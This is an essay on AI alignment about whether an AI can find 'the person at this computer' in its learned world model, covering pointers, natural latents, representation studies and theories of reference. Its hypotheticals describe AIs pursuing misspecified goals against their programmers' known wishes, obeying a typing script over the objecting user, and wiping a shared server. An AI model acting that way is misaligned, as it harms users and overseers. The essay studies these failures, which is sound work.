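# Can an AI find humans and computers in the world without formal definitions?

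## What does it mean for an AI to find humans and computers in the world?

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Some of them would state an advanced AI's goal in everyday words, such as "do what the person at this computer wants." Nobody has written an exact definition of "person", "computer" or "wants". The AI would instead learn from data what the words refer to, and then act on the instruction.

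The AI in this example starts with webcam pixels, keystrokes and network traffic. From this raw input it learns a *world model*, an internal representation of how the world is and how it changes. A good world model predicts what comes next, for instance that the typing will stop when the chair empties and resume some minutes later in the same style. These predictions are easy to make if the model represents a person who left the room and came back. The AI infers the person, along with the person's mood and plans, from the pixels and keystrokes. This makes them *latent variables*, which are quantities in a model that the system infers from observations and never observes directly.

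Human minds are in the same position, as John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), an essay on what human values are about. People think about trees, rocks and cars, but their eyes detect only light. He notes that even a perfect reasoner could not deduce the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

The *ontology* of a world model is the set of objects, properties and variables it uses to describe the world. An office worker's ontology includes people, desks and emails. A model that described the same office as a cloud of atoms, or as statistical regularities in a webcam image of it, might predict the image just as well without including people in its ontology.

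A *referent* is the thing in the world that a word or an internal concept is about. The referent of "the person at this computer" is one particular human being. A *pointer* is whatever connects an AI's goal to one concept in its world model, and through that concept to a referent. Either link can fail. Engineers might connect the goal to the wrong concept, such as "face-shaped region of the webcam image", and then a photograph taped in front of the lens would satisfy the goal as well as a real user. Or they might connect it to exactly the concept they meant, but nothing in the world may match that concept. In Wentworth's example, someone can sincerely care whether ghosts are happy, but an AI built to help that person would have no ghosts to find.

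If engineers avoid pointers by stating the goal in terms of sensor readings alone, the AI can miss what people care about, as Wentworth's opening example shows. An AI shows people pictures from various possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is under way in an obscure country, but the pictures happen not to show it, and people rank that world as high as a peaceful one. When the pictures do include mass graves, probably from news broadcasts, people rank the world low. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news. People care about the victims, but their rankings reflect only what they saw. Similarly, the user at the computer wants the files to exist on the backup drive, not just to see a message that they do.

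Wentworth calls the general difficulty the pointers problem. The problem is to work out which variables in the environment, or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's own model, and what "correspond" means. An AI that reasons within the human's world model inherits the human's mistakes, but a better model may contain no counterpart for the things the human cares about. Wentworth does think that some concepts have real referents. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps to predict the next, so even an alien with a very different world model could notice the pattern. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), an essay on the kinds of concept that a mathematical theory should cover, also explains a concept's connection to reality in terms of prediction. Anyone who has the concept should recognise new examples and predict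 their properties, which takes more than remembering old ones.

### Why a written definition fails

The obvious alternative is to define these concepts formally. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. Programming languages have no term for happiness, so the programmer must define it. Defining it in other human words isn't enough, because those words would need definitions too. The definition must ultimately use only terms the programming language contains, which are mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers.

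"Person" is hard to define precisely, even though people and computers look easier to define than happiness because one can touch them. If a person is anything that contains a human genome, then a corpse and cells growing in a laboratory dish both count as people. Adding "alive" excludes the corpse but not the cells. "A living human organism" excludes the cells too, but then "organism" needs a definition. The human genome also differs a little from person to person, so a program cannot look it up as a fixed string, and somebody has to decide how much difference to allow. A definition by behaviour, such as "anything that can hold a conversation", includes chatbots and excludes newborn babies.

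Computers go the same way. "A device that processes information" covers a thermostat, which takes in a temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the boiler on or off. "A device that runs a stored program" covers many washing machines. It also covers the small processors inside a laptop's own webcam and battery, so that "this computer" turns out to be several. If the definition demands a screen and a keyboard, the servers in a data centre drop out. (Theorists also dispute what makes any physical system a computer in the first place.)

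None of this proves that no good definition exists. *Superintelligence 14*, a guide to part of Bostrom's book for an online reading group, raises the objection that the famous failures came from a few people who spent little time on the task. A thousand researchers working for a decade might get much further with a definition of "computer". For human values, the guide gives the usual reply that a specification with one small mistake may be worth almost nothing, like a phone number with one wrong digit, though it adds that people disagree about how far this is true.

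A better-worded definition would still solve only part of the problem. Dictionary definitions work for people because people already have most of the concepts in them. A program has to get from pixels to "organism" or "device", and even the best English definition of a human being doesn't specify how.

### Three different kinds of concept

"Person", "computer" and "wants" are hard to define for different reasons, and an AI that learned one of them well might still do badly on the others.

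By a person, the instruction means a human being, which is a member of a biological kind. Humans share ancestry, anatomy and most of their genome, so knowledge of one is a good guide to others. They also belong to a moral kind, since calling something a person usually means that its wishes count. In ordinary life the two kinds have the same members, so nobody needs to choose between them. In unusual cases the choice matters, and anatomical data can't settle it. "Person" seems a strong example of a pattern described in a reader's comment on *A Test Suite for Concepts*. The commenter argues that the definitions of words such as "honesty" and "pest" include a judgement of good or bad, and that probably all human concepts do to some degree.

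Computers are a functional kind. A phone and a mainframe have little in common in shape or size, and people call them both computers because of what they do. Another reader of the same essay worries that some intelligent systems might not pick up on the concept of a chair, because rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats are alike mainly in being suitable for one person to sit on, whereas dogs are alike in a different way. The same worry applies to computers, but less strongly, because an AI that has to install software and save files has plenty of use for the concept of a computer, even if it never sits down and has little use for the concept of a chair.

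A want is a state that observers ascribe to a mind. They cannot see it directly, so they infer it from what somebody says and does, and even a complete record of behaviour may not settle what that person wants. In Wentworth's example, a person may care about the happiness of strangers whom they will never affect, yet none of the person's choices could reveal how much. Finding wants also requires some idea of which things can have them.

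The instruction also requires the AI to identify particular individuals. "Person" and "computer" name categories, whereas "this computer" and "the person at it" refer to individuals. An AI with a flawless concept of a human being could still serve the wrong human. *A Test Suite for Concepts* deliberately distinguishes categories from individuals, and its examples include both dogs in general and a fictitious dog called Fido.

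### Specifying a goal indirectly

The instruction is an *indirect specification*, which states a goal by reference to something the AI must find or work out, without listing what the person wants. Bostrom calls this approach to an AI's values "indirect normativity", in contrast to direct specification, where the designers figure out what people value and code it in. The reference may be to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions, as Pablo writes in the encyclopedia entry *Indirect normativity*. A well-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes roughly as doing what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast and knew themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things. *Indirect decision theory* expresses a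 similar idea as a utility function, which gives every possible world *w* a number *U*(*w*) for how good "I" would judge *w* to be after idealised reflection. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, offered an early formal version that uses recorded data about a human in place of a definition of one. The instruction about the person at the computer is very close to "Do what I want", which a member of the reading group on Bostrom's book described as the limiting case.

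Telling an AI to do what people want is attractive because the goal tolerates error. In a reply under *What is paul-boxing?*, a discussion of Christiano's proposal, the writer (apparently Christiano himself) warns against specifying values through language or through the definition of a human mind. He says such weak descriptions should only support an edict like "do whatever it is that people want", together with advice such as "when the time comes, ask people". He considers these targets much less fragile than a direct statement of human values. This is a good point as far as people's wishes are concerned. If the AI wrongly believes that the user likes long emails, the user can say otherwise, and the goal itself gives the AI a reason to listen.

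But the AI has to know whom to ask. Each of these formulas contains a word for the one whose wishes count: "people", "existing humans", "I". A mistake about who that word refers to does not correct itself in the same way. Suppose the AI's concept of the person at the computer covers whatever produces input at the keyboard. The AI would then treat a script that types commands as the user, and if the actual user objected from across the room, the AI would have no reason under its goal to treat the objection as relevant. The AI also cannot settle doubts about who the person is by asking that person. An indirect goal removes the need to describe human wishes in advance, but it works only if the AI first finds the right human.

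### Three questions about the pointer

Whether the instruction could work depends first on whether the model has the concept. A system might predict pixels and keystrokes very well without any variable that corresponds to human beings. Today's language models use the word "person" fluently, which is some evidence that they have the concept, but weaker evidence than the same fluency in a human speaker. The reason, as *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains, is that exams written for people are valid tests of a language model only if it misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. Otherwise, a high score may show only an illusion of understanding, which the paper calls a "potemkin".

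Even if a learned model contains the concept of a human, engineers still have to pick it out. The model's variables have no reliable labels, and several may agree in everyday cases. For example, "human being", "human body", "whoever is typing" and "owner of this account" all refer to the same individual on a normal working day. Engineers have to connect the AI's goal to one of these variables without knowing beforehand what form the model will take. Alignment researchers call this problem *ontology identification*.

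Even if the pointer is correct when the engineers install it, it may not stay correct as the AI learns and acts. Learning can change the AI's ontology, so that the entry the engineers tied the goal to splits into several or disappears. An AI that pursues its goal hard may also bring about situations unlike any the engineers checked. In those situations, a *proxy*, something that matches the intended concept in ordinary cases, can differ from that concept.

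Four cases make these questions concrete, and each of them strains a different part of the instruction.

- A mannequin sits in the chair in front of the screen. It has the outline of a person, and a concept that the AI learned mostly from shapes will cover it.
- The user is on a video call, and operates the computer remotely from another city. The webcam shows an empty chair and the screen shows a face. "At this computer" now has to mean control of the machine rather than closeness to it, and the referent is the distant human, of whom the face on the screen is only a picture. If a technician sits down at the keyboard during the call, two humans fit the description.
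- A brain emulation, a program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain, sends the computer its requests. It has no body and no genome. *Superintelligence 14* reports Bostrom's view that emulations are likely to have human desires, at least at the start, so "wants" fits the emulation more comfortably than "human" does. Whether its wants should count is a moral question, and biology does not answer it.
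- The computer is a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a separate computer inside a physical one. A single server can run many of them, and its operators can move one to another server while it is running. A user who says "this computer" may mean the virtual machine, the server, or the laptop on which the virtual machine's desktop appears. If the user's next request is to erase this computer's disk, an AI that picks the server will destroy the files of everyone else on it.

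## Will a learned world model contain the concepts of human and computer?

An AI is more likely to learn the concepts of human and computer if there are few good ways to organise the data it learns from. Kaj Sotala (2015) hypothesised in *Concept Safety* that for a given learning task and kind of data there is an optimal organisation, which learners will tend to reach. An AI and a human might then arrive at similar concepts even if their learning mechanisms have little in common. If there were instead countless equally good ways to organise the same data, an AI might predict everything that happens in an office with a model that has no people or computers in it.

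A commenter on the essay thought this followed almost by definition, because any fixed data, computing limits and criteria of success allow only one optimum, apart from different encodings of the same solution. He gave the example of Gabor filters, which respond to small striped patches at particular angles. The brain's primary visual cortex breaks images down with these filters, and most layered machine vision systems learn similar ones from natural images.

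Sotala replied that an optimal organisation becomes a shared one only if two further assumptions hold: the same organisation is optimal for both living cells and digital computers, and the human brain has evolved close to it. He doubted that the first is literally true. He thought the second probably holds better for some subjects than for others. People combine sight and touch in nearly the statistically optimal way, but abstract mathematics is recent in evolutionary terms, so he expected the brain to represent it badly. Recognising other people is not recent, so "human" should be one of the brain's better concepts. But Sotala also saw evidence that the brain has specialised machinery for understanding people, which an AI would lack.

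Sotala wrote a workshop paper on the same idea. In *My new paper*, which announces it, he distinguishes defining a concept from specifying it. Defining a concept means listing necessary and sufficient criteria for it. Designers can specify a concept without such a list by building a system that will learn it, much as you can teach someone what the moon is by pointing at it. This only works if the learner tends to notice the same things as the teacher.

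John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a physical reason why a learned world model might contain the concepts of human and computer. His project introduction, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), starts from the observation that most of the detail in a physical system makes no difference far away. For example, a gear consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but predicting how the gearbox will behave requires only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth hypothesizes that most physical systems allow such small summaries, that these summaries are the concepts people use in daily life, and that a wide variety of learners will come to use roughly the same ones. He treats this as mainly an empirical claim, and wrote that researchers lacked the tools to test it.

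*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a long review of Wentworth's work, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular piece of mathematics describes those abstractions. Either could be true without the other. The review also points out that "similar" must be defined fairly strictly. One system might track a gear's speed and its temperature, while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. Because the weights can vary smoothly, there could be endless slightly different concepts. Wentworth's hypothesis therefore requires the useful concepts to form a roughly discrete set that includes "person" but not "person plus 30% of the chair".

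### Natural latents

The mathematics concerns a kind of latent variable called a *natural latent*. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal introduction, illustrates the idea with an artist who draws random green and purple lines, then sends a friend a copy with only the green lines. The friend adds purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent over the two pictures because they contain everything that either picture reveals about the other, and nothing else.

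Formally, let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two parts of a system and let Λ be a latent variable. Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

- *Mediation*: given the value of Λ, the parts are independent of each other, so that *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: each part on its own is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

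Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. A constant is perfectly redundant, since one can work it out from anything, but it explains no dependence between the parts. A complete copy of *X*₁ mediates perfectly, but one usually can't work it out from *X*₂. Temperature satisfies both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. An observer can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once they know it, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in another.

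Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use the two conditions to ask when one agent's concept must have a counterpart in another agent's model. In their setup, Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the same environment. The models make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each has a latent variable that mediates between the two parts, but the latents may otherwise be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the value of Alice's latent is guaranteed to be computable from the value of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if Alice's latent is natural.

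To see why naturalness is enough, suppose Bob's latent has a fixed value. *X*₁ and *X*₂ are then independent, because Bob's latent mediates. But *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) always agree, because both equal Alice's latent. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has only one possible value for each value of Bob's.

For the converse, Bob might use all of *X*₁ as his latent, which is allowed but unhelpful. Alice's latent must then follow from *X*₁ alone. Bob might instead use *X*₂, so her latent must also follow from *X*₂ alone. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

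Real concepts satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the size of the errors matters. Wentworth and Lorell measure them in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. The mediation error, ε_med, is the divergence between the true distribution and one in which the parts are exactly independent given Bob's latent. The other error, ε_red, is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing only one part. Anyone who knows Bob's latent is uncertain about Alice's by at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits. This bound is for two parts and gets worse as the number of parts grows, so grouping many small observations into a few large ones helps.

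This result is encouraging if Alice is the user and Bob is the AI. The AI's model will contain the user's concept of a person, however the model is arranged, as long as that concept is a natural latent over things that both predict in the same way and the AI's latents explain how those things depend on each other. Their other predictions can differ, which matters because an advanced AI should predict many things better than the user does.

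However, the theorem does not guarantee that the AI has a separate variable for the person. The user's concept must be a function of the AI's latent, but that function can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose that *X*₁ is the morning's webcam footage and *X*₂ is the afternoon's. An AI that stored the morning's footage pixel by pixel, and used that as its latent, would meet the theorem's requirements. The user's concept would be a function of that latent only in the sense that a face is a function of the pixels in a photograph. Wentworth and Lorell do give a reason to expect a separate variable. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so a system with limited capacity should tend to represent it. They offer this as an intuition and do not prove it.

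### A coin flipped 1,000 times

A biased coin illustrates approximate redundancy. Its bias is the probability *p* that it lands heads. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* considers 1,000 flips and treats the first 500 as one part and the last 500 as the other. Given the bias, the halves are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately because the share of heads in either half gives roughly the same estimate of *p*, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/500). If *p* is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.022, so each half will usually give an estimate between 0.58 and 0.62.

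With only three flips, each treated as a part, there is no natural latent. A single flip is not enough to determine the bias. Any latent recoverable from the first flip would carry the same information as that flip, and the other two flips don't reveal how the first one landed.

Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors for a similar case. Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes the median of each batch, which for coin flips is the more common result. Beforehand, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Someone who has seen only the second batch will be uncertain about the median of the first by 0.058 bits on average. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so by the theorem, someone who knows the bias will be uncertain about the median by at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, on average. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about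 0.03 of one half, where the more common result could easily differ between batches. Carol's median is redundant but does not mediate, so it is not a natural latent. If she knows only that heads were more common, the bias might be 0.51 or 0.99, and she can still learn a lot about the second batch from the first.

### Do humans meet the conditions?

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* discusses the category of dogs, and most of the discussion carries over to humans. One dog is not enough to learn that dogs usually have four legs, because that dog may have three. So the essay takes large random sets of dogs, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000 in each, as the parts. Each set gives a decent estimate of what dogs are like in general. Beyond that, the dogs in one set reveal little about those in another, apart from the occasional pair of siblings.

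You could likewise learn the usual human height, lifespan and number of limbs, that humans talk, and most of what human genomes have in common from a random thousand humans, and nearly the same from another random thousand. The two sets would also have links that these general properties don't explain, such as family and native language, but those links are weak in random samples from the whole world. In this sense, the general properties of humans are about as good a natural latent as those of dogs.

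Whether one particular thing is a human is a separate latent, and its parts are that thing's own features. A face, a voice, a way of walking, a genome and a sensible answer to a question all indicate that the thing is a human, and an observer could leave out several of them and still reach that conclusion. A mannequin has a human outline but never moves, talks or types, so a learner with access to many features will classify it as something else. A brain emulation is harder to classify because it has the conversation and wishes of a human but no body or genome. Its features give different answers, and the two conditions don't settle which is right.

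The parts have to be large enough to identify the whole here too. A square centimetre of the webcam image might show only a grey sleeve, which a person or a mannequin could be wearing. A drop of blood would distinguish the two, but the AI in the office has no blood sample.

The choice of parts causes more trouble when the AI has to find one individual. Monday's footage and Friday's footage both contain the user's face and habits, but also the same chair, wallpaper and scratch on the lens. A natural latent over the two recordings includes everything they share, so it would be the user and the furniture together. An AI that also had the user's phone calls from a train could separate the two, because the calls would include the user but not the room. The natural latent also depends on the choice of parts in the essay's physical examples. Two gas-filled pistons that push against each other reach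 the same pressure but can keep different temperatures and densities. The natural latent across the pair is only the pressure, while within either piston it also includes temperature and density.

### Do computers?

Abstraction works very well inside a single computer. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe how one can ignore the individual electrons in a chip and track voltages, then ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as an ideal logical circuit. Each step discards nearly all the information, yet one can usually predict what the machine will do almost as well. An AI predicting the contents of a screen has good reason to use the same abstractions.

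Computers are a less tidy category than humans. An observer could learn a good deal about a thousand computers by studying another random thousand, such as the file formats they can open and the network standards they follow, but much of this is convention. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* answers a similar worry about laws, which people also choose. Once many police officers and courts apply the same laws, an observer can learn those laws from any large group of officials. Even an alien that modelled the officials would need the laws in its model. No single person can change the laws by classifying things differently, because many other people would have to change their behaviour. The same reasoning applies to file formats.

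People can also change which categories exist by building things. In the essay's example, minivans and pickup trucks form two separate clusters, but manufacturers could fill the gap with new kinds of vehicle. They have largely filled the gap between computers and appliances, since televisions, cars and thermostats now contain processors and run software. Humans are still a separate cluster because nothing alive today is halfway between a human and a chimpanzee.

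One commenter thinks the essay's account of categories is circular. A learner is supposed to get the general properties of dogs from a set of dogs, but to assemble that set it must already know what dogs are like. The reply compares this to a pair of simultaneous equations. The cluster's membership depends on its properties, and its properties depend on its membership, but the equations together usually have only a few solutions. Standard clustering algorithms find these by guessing either the membership or the properties, calculating the other and repeating. This seems right, but the reply admits that it leaves open which features the learner should compare. Nearly any broad selection of features gives the same cluster of humans. The choice matters more for computers, since a learner that compared shapes and materials might group a phone with a pocket mirror and a mainframe with a wardrobe.

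The same commenter suspects that the best concepts depend more on what one can do with them than on statistics. Pressing on one tooth of a gear turns the whole gear, which is why "gear" is a useful concept. This supports the case that an AI working in an office would learn the concept "computer", but an AI with different work might divide up the machines differently. According to a comment under *A Test Suite for Concepts*, agents with different senses, experiences and goals will end up with different concepts, though the commenter hopes that some are so useful that nearly all agents will learn them. The essay criticizes work on natural latents because it keeps returning to gases, dogs and coins and very rarely deals with anything as abstract as friendship or loyalty. So an AI may not learn "person" as a moral category even if it learns "human" as a biological one.

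### Evidence from trained networks

Neural networks offer a more direct test. *Asking without Telling* (2020) reports an early one on BERT and ELMo, two language models from the late 2010s. Researchers trained classifiers to answer yes-or-no questions from the models' internal representations, but made each classifier sort its examples into unlabelled subclasses first. Some of the subclasses that emerged from the representations clearly matched familiar categories, including whether a name belongs to a person. This is modest evidence, because writers treat the names of people differently from the names of rivers, and a model could learn that distinction from grammar while learning very little about people.

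*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) made the much broader claim that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some of the networks learn from images and others from text. To test this, Huh and colleagues showed pictures to vision models and gave the captions to language models. For each item, they listed the ten nearest neighbours in each model's representation and measured how much the lists overlapped. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the best scores were only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning that the two lists shared between one and two neighbours on average. Chance would produce a score of only about 0.01 among about a thousand items. Huh and colleagues left open whether a score of 0.16 means strong alignment with some noise, or poor alignment.

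Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported more striking results the next year in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model represents a text, and different models produce lists that look unrelated. They trained a system to translate one model's embeddings into another's without ever giving it both models' embeddings of the same text. For the best pairs of models, the translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 to the true embeddings, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The system could also match more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without a mistake. This could only work if the two models arranged texts very similarly, because the system had no other information about which embeddings corresponded.

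Two studies from 2025 compared models with people directly, and they give different impressions. Du and colleagues (2025) studied object concepts in multimodal language models by asking the models which of three objects was least like the others. From 4.7 million such choices about 1,854 objects, they derived 66 dimensions that accounted for the models' judgements. Many of the dimensions were easy to interpret, such as being an animal or being food, and they resembled the dimensions that researchers had derived from human choices.

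*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models with people on 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. The models grouped the items into broad categories much as people do. But their representations only weakly captured people's judgements of how typical an item is of its category, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. An AI with this weakness would put ordinary humans in the right category, but it might disagree with people about which cases are borderline.

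Critics have also questioned the measurements. Ciernik and colleagues (2025) showed that two vision models can look similar on one set of images and less so on another, and that the consistency of their similarity across image sets depends heavily on the models' training objective. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common similarity scores rise as networks get wider or deeper, even without any real agreement. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data. Most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry then disappeared, but the models still agreed about which items are near neighbours. Near neighbours are the more relevant measure of whether a model groups humans together, so the correction matters less for that question than for the idea of a single shared model of reality.

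Training data is a bigger problem for the general hypothesis. These models all learned from photographs, captions and text that humans made, and much of it overlaps, so their agreement may reflect human concepts that were already in the data. The AI in the office would also have plenty of human-made data, so this effect would probably help it. But a system that learned only from radio signals or microscope slides might well organise the world differently, and the experiments do not show that every good learner would find humans. Chan, Lang and Jenner also cite an experiment in which small networks that learned to compose the elements of mathematical groups ended up with different representations, even with the same architecture and the same order of training data.

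Animals show a similar mixture, in that very different brains seem to share broad features but often differ in the details. Chan, Lang and Jenner quote Jan Kirchner, who writes in an overview that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to particular orientations. Only some animals, however, arrange these neurons in a pinwheel pattern.

### Moral boundaries and prediction

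The arguments so far concern categories that help with prediction. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) objects that "the boundaries of moral categories are not predictively natural entities". A learner draws boundaries where they help it predict, and these may not be the boundaries that matter morally. He also argues that a superintelligent AI would divide up the world in its own way. It might, for example, tag every biological cell in the solar system. He asks how an instruction like "do the right thing" could carry over to such a model.

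Even an AI that tracked cells individually would save a great deal of computation by also representing the body they belong to, because the cells in one body come from a single fertilised egg and move around together. Engineers who understand electrons still talk about computers for the same reason.

The point about moral boundaries is stronger. A model can predict an embryo's gradual development from its age, size and cell activity. No prediction about the embryo's body requires the model to represent when the embryo becomes a person. Similarly, doctors can completely describe the condition of a patient whose brain has stopped working but whose heart is still beating, yet disagree about whether a person is there. If people want the AI to draw the line in a particular place, they can't rely on it to learn where by predicting bodies.

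An AI could still learn whom people count as a person, because this affects what they do. Hospitals, courts and undertakers all treat a person differently from a body, and an AI has to know which is which to predict them. This is the same argument as the one about laws, and it answers much of Yudkowsky's objection. But the AI would learn whom people count, which is not the same as who ought to count. In a slave-owning society, an AI would have predicted the courts best with a concept of a legal person that excluded slaves. The AI also can't learn a practice that people haven't settled yet, such as whether to count brain emulations as people.

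These cases rarely matter for the instruction about the person at this computer, because an adult who is typing is a human by any biological standard and a person by any moral standard in use today.

### What makes a concept about real humans?

Even if the AI's model contains a variable that behaves just as a concept of humans should, we would still need to explain why the variable refers to humans and not to something else that would fit the AI's predictions equally well.

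The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that the truth of a whole set of sentences cannot determine what their words refer to. For example, suppose a permutation swaps a user called Anna with the lamp on her desk and leaves everything else alone. We can use it to reinterpret the language, so that "Anna" refers to the lamp and "is typing" applies to whatever the permutation maps the things that are really typing to. If Anna is really typing, "is typing" now applies to the lamp, so "Anna is typing" is still true, but it is about the lamp. Reinterpreting every name and predicate in this way preserves the truth value of every sentence. For the same reason, an AI's predictive success cannot by itself make one of its variables refer to Anna.

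Wentworth and Lorell start from a related worry, which they take from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that models with very different internal structures can make the same predictions. Their theorem limits how different the structures can be, but it relates the models only to each other, not to the world. If Alice and Bob both watched the same faked video, their latents might translate perfectly into each other without referring to a real person.

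David Lewis replied to Putnam in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984). He argued that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things. When a word's use fits several properties, the word refers to the most natural one. Being human is natural by this standard, whereas being whatever the permutation produces from a human is not. Putnam had already objected that any such rule is just one more sentence to reinterpret. Lewis answered that naturalness is a fact about the world, and that it constrains reference whether or not anyone states the rule or has a theory about it.

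Natural latents give this idea some mathematical content. You can learn a great deal about the next thousand humans by studying a random thousand, but studying a thousand objects from a scrambled category that includes lamps, spoons and clouds would teach you almost nothing about the rest. The translation experiment by Jha and colleagues also supports the idea, since a translator could not match thousands of embeddings by their arrangement alone if many different pairings fitted equally well. Still, Lewis's rule only excludes bizarre candidates. It gives little help in choosing between "human being", "human body" and "human or human emulation", which are all fairly natural, so engineers who want a particular one will have to identify it in some other way.

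Another tradition, externalism, holds that what a word or concept refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as which things caused people to start using it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) apply this view to neural networks in *Making AI Intelligible*. They discuss SmartCredit, an imaginary system that rates loan applicants, and argue that inspecting the network is not enough to find out what its outputs mean. One also has to look at how the system came about and how it relates to people and things around it. They add that theories of reference were written with humans in mind and need adjusting before they fit a machine.

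For the AI in the office, externalism gives a plausible answer to Putnam. Anna's face has affected the webcam thousands of times and helped to shape one of the AI's variables, while the lamp has shaped a different one. But the causes of a variable can leave it unclear what the variable refers to. If the training photographs came from clothes shops, and a tenth of the figures in them were mannequins, then both humans and mannequins caused the variable to form. We could say that it refers to humans and that the AI sometimes mistakes mannequins for them, or that it refers to human-shaped figures and the AI makes no mistake.

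Models that learn only from text raise a further difficulty, because nothing in their training connects them directly to a human face. "The Vector Grounding Problem", by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023), asks how the vectors inside a language model, which training has adjusted only in response to text, could be about anything beyond text. They answer that an internal state has to carry information about something in the world, and that the system has to have been shaped so that carrying it is the state's function. Text can meet the first condition, since people wrote it about the world. The second is harder to meet, because the usual training rewards a model for predicting the next word, whether or not what it predicts is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training on human judgements can meet it, because people reward answers partly for being correct about the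 world, and that ordinary text training may do so in limited areas. They do not think cameras or a robot body are required, or that adding them would be enough.

If they are right, a language model's concept of a human can refer to humans even though the model has never received an image of one. But a concept that refers to humans can still be applied to the wrong thing, as when somebody greets a mannequin in a dark shop. An AI with a variable that refers to humans under any of these theories could make the same mistake, and it would then follow the instructions of whoever put the mannequin there.

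## How can the right concept be picked out inside the model?

An AI can have an accurate concept of the person at the computer and still pursue a goal unrelated to that person. The concept is part of the world model the AI uses to make predictions, and improving that model does not by itself change the AI's goal.

In a much-discussed example, programmers tell an AI to make humans happy, and it sets about putting everyone on a dopamine drip. Richard Loosemore, a critic of such stories, objected that an AI so confused about happiness would misunderstand much else and never become powerful. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replies that Yudkowsky expects the AI to understand that its programmers never wanted the drip and now regard the goal as a mistake. He thinks it would carry on anyway, because nobody had built it to do what its programmers want.

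The same could be true of an office AI whose goal is to obey whatever types at the keyboard. It may correctly predict that a script's commands would horrify the user, but the user is not part of its goal, so the prediction gives it no reason to stop.

Giving the AI the goal of doing what its instructions really mean would not by itself fix this. Engineers have to build in that goal before the system is clever enough to understand them. They can't wait for the finished AI to explain what they should have written, because it will act on whatever they wrote at the start. They also need a pointer to the concept "what the instruction means", which may be harder to find than "person" because a mind may store the meanings of different kinds of words in quite different ways.

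Some people still prefer to rely on the AI's understanding of language, because language tolerates errors. A theorem prover that accepts one false premise may be able to prove anything, whereas people can usually understand a sentence with a wrong word. Others reply that an AI has to turn an English sentence into some internal goal before it can act, and this extra step can go wrong. Both points seem right. An AI that interprets instructions can correct a slip in their wording, but not a mistake in the part of the system that makes it interpret and obey them.

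A more serious objection is that the argument assumes programmers write the goal by hand, which nobody does for a language model. Training adjusts a single network until it responds to requests in ways that people approve of, and the result usually acts on the ordinary meaning of a request. So the argument supports only the conclusion that an AI might fail to act on what it understands. However, people's approval during training doesn't reveal which concept the network acts on. If everyone who typed commands during training was a legitimate user, then training rewarded "obey the user" and "obey the keyboard" equally.

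### The diamond maximiser

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, studies the problem with a goal that should be much easier than finding a person. The goal is to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. To exclude other difficulties, the article assumes that the program has unlimited computing power, that the rest of the universe can't affect its processor, and that there are no other agents like it.

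The programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, because protons consist of quarks, which may consist of something else. Even if they know all of physics, they may not know how to find diamonds in the AI's world model.

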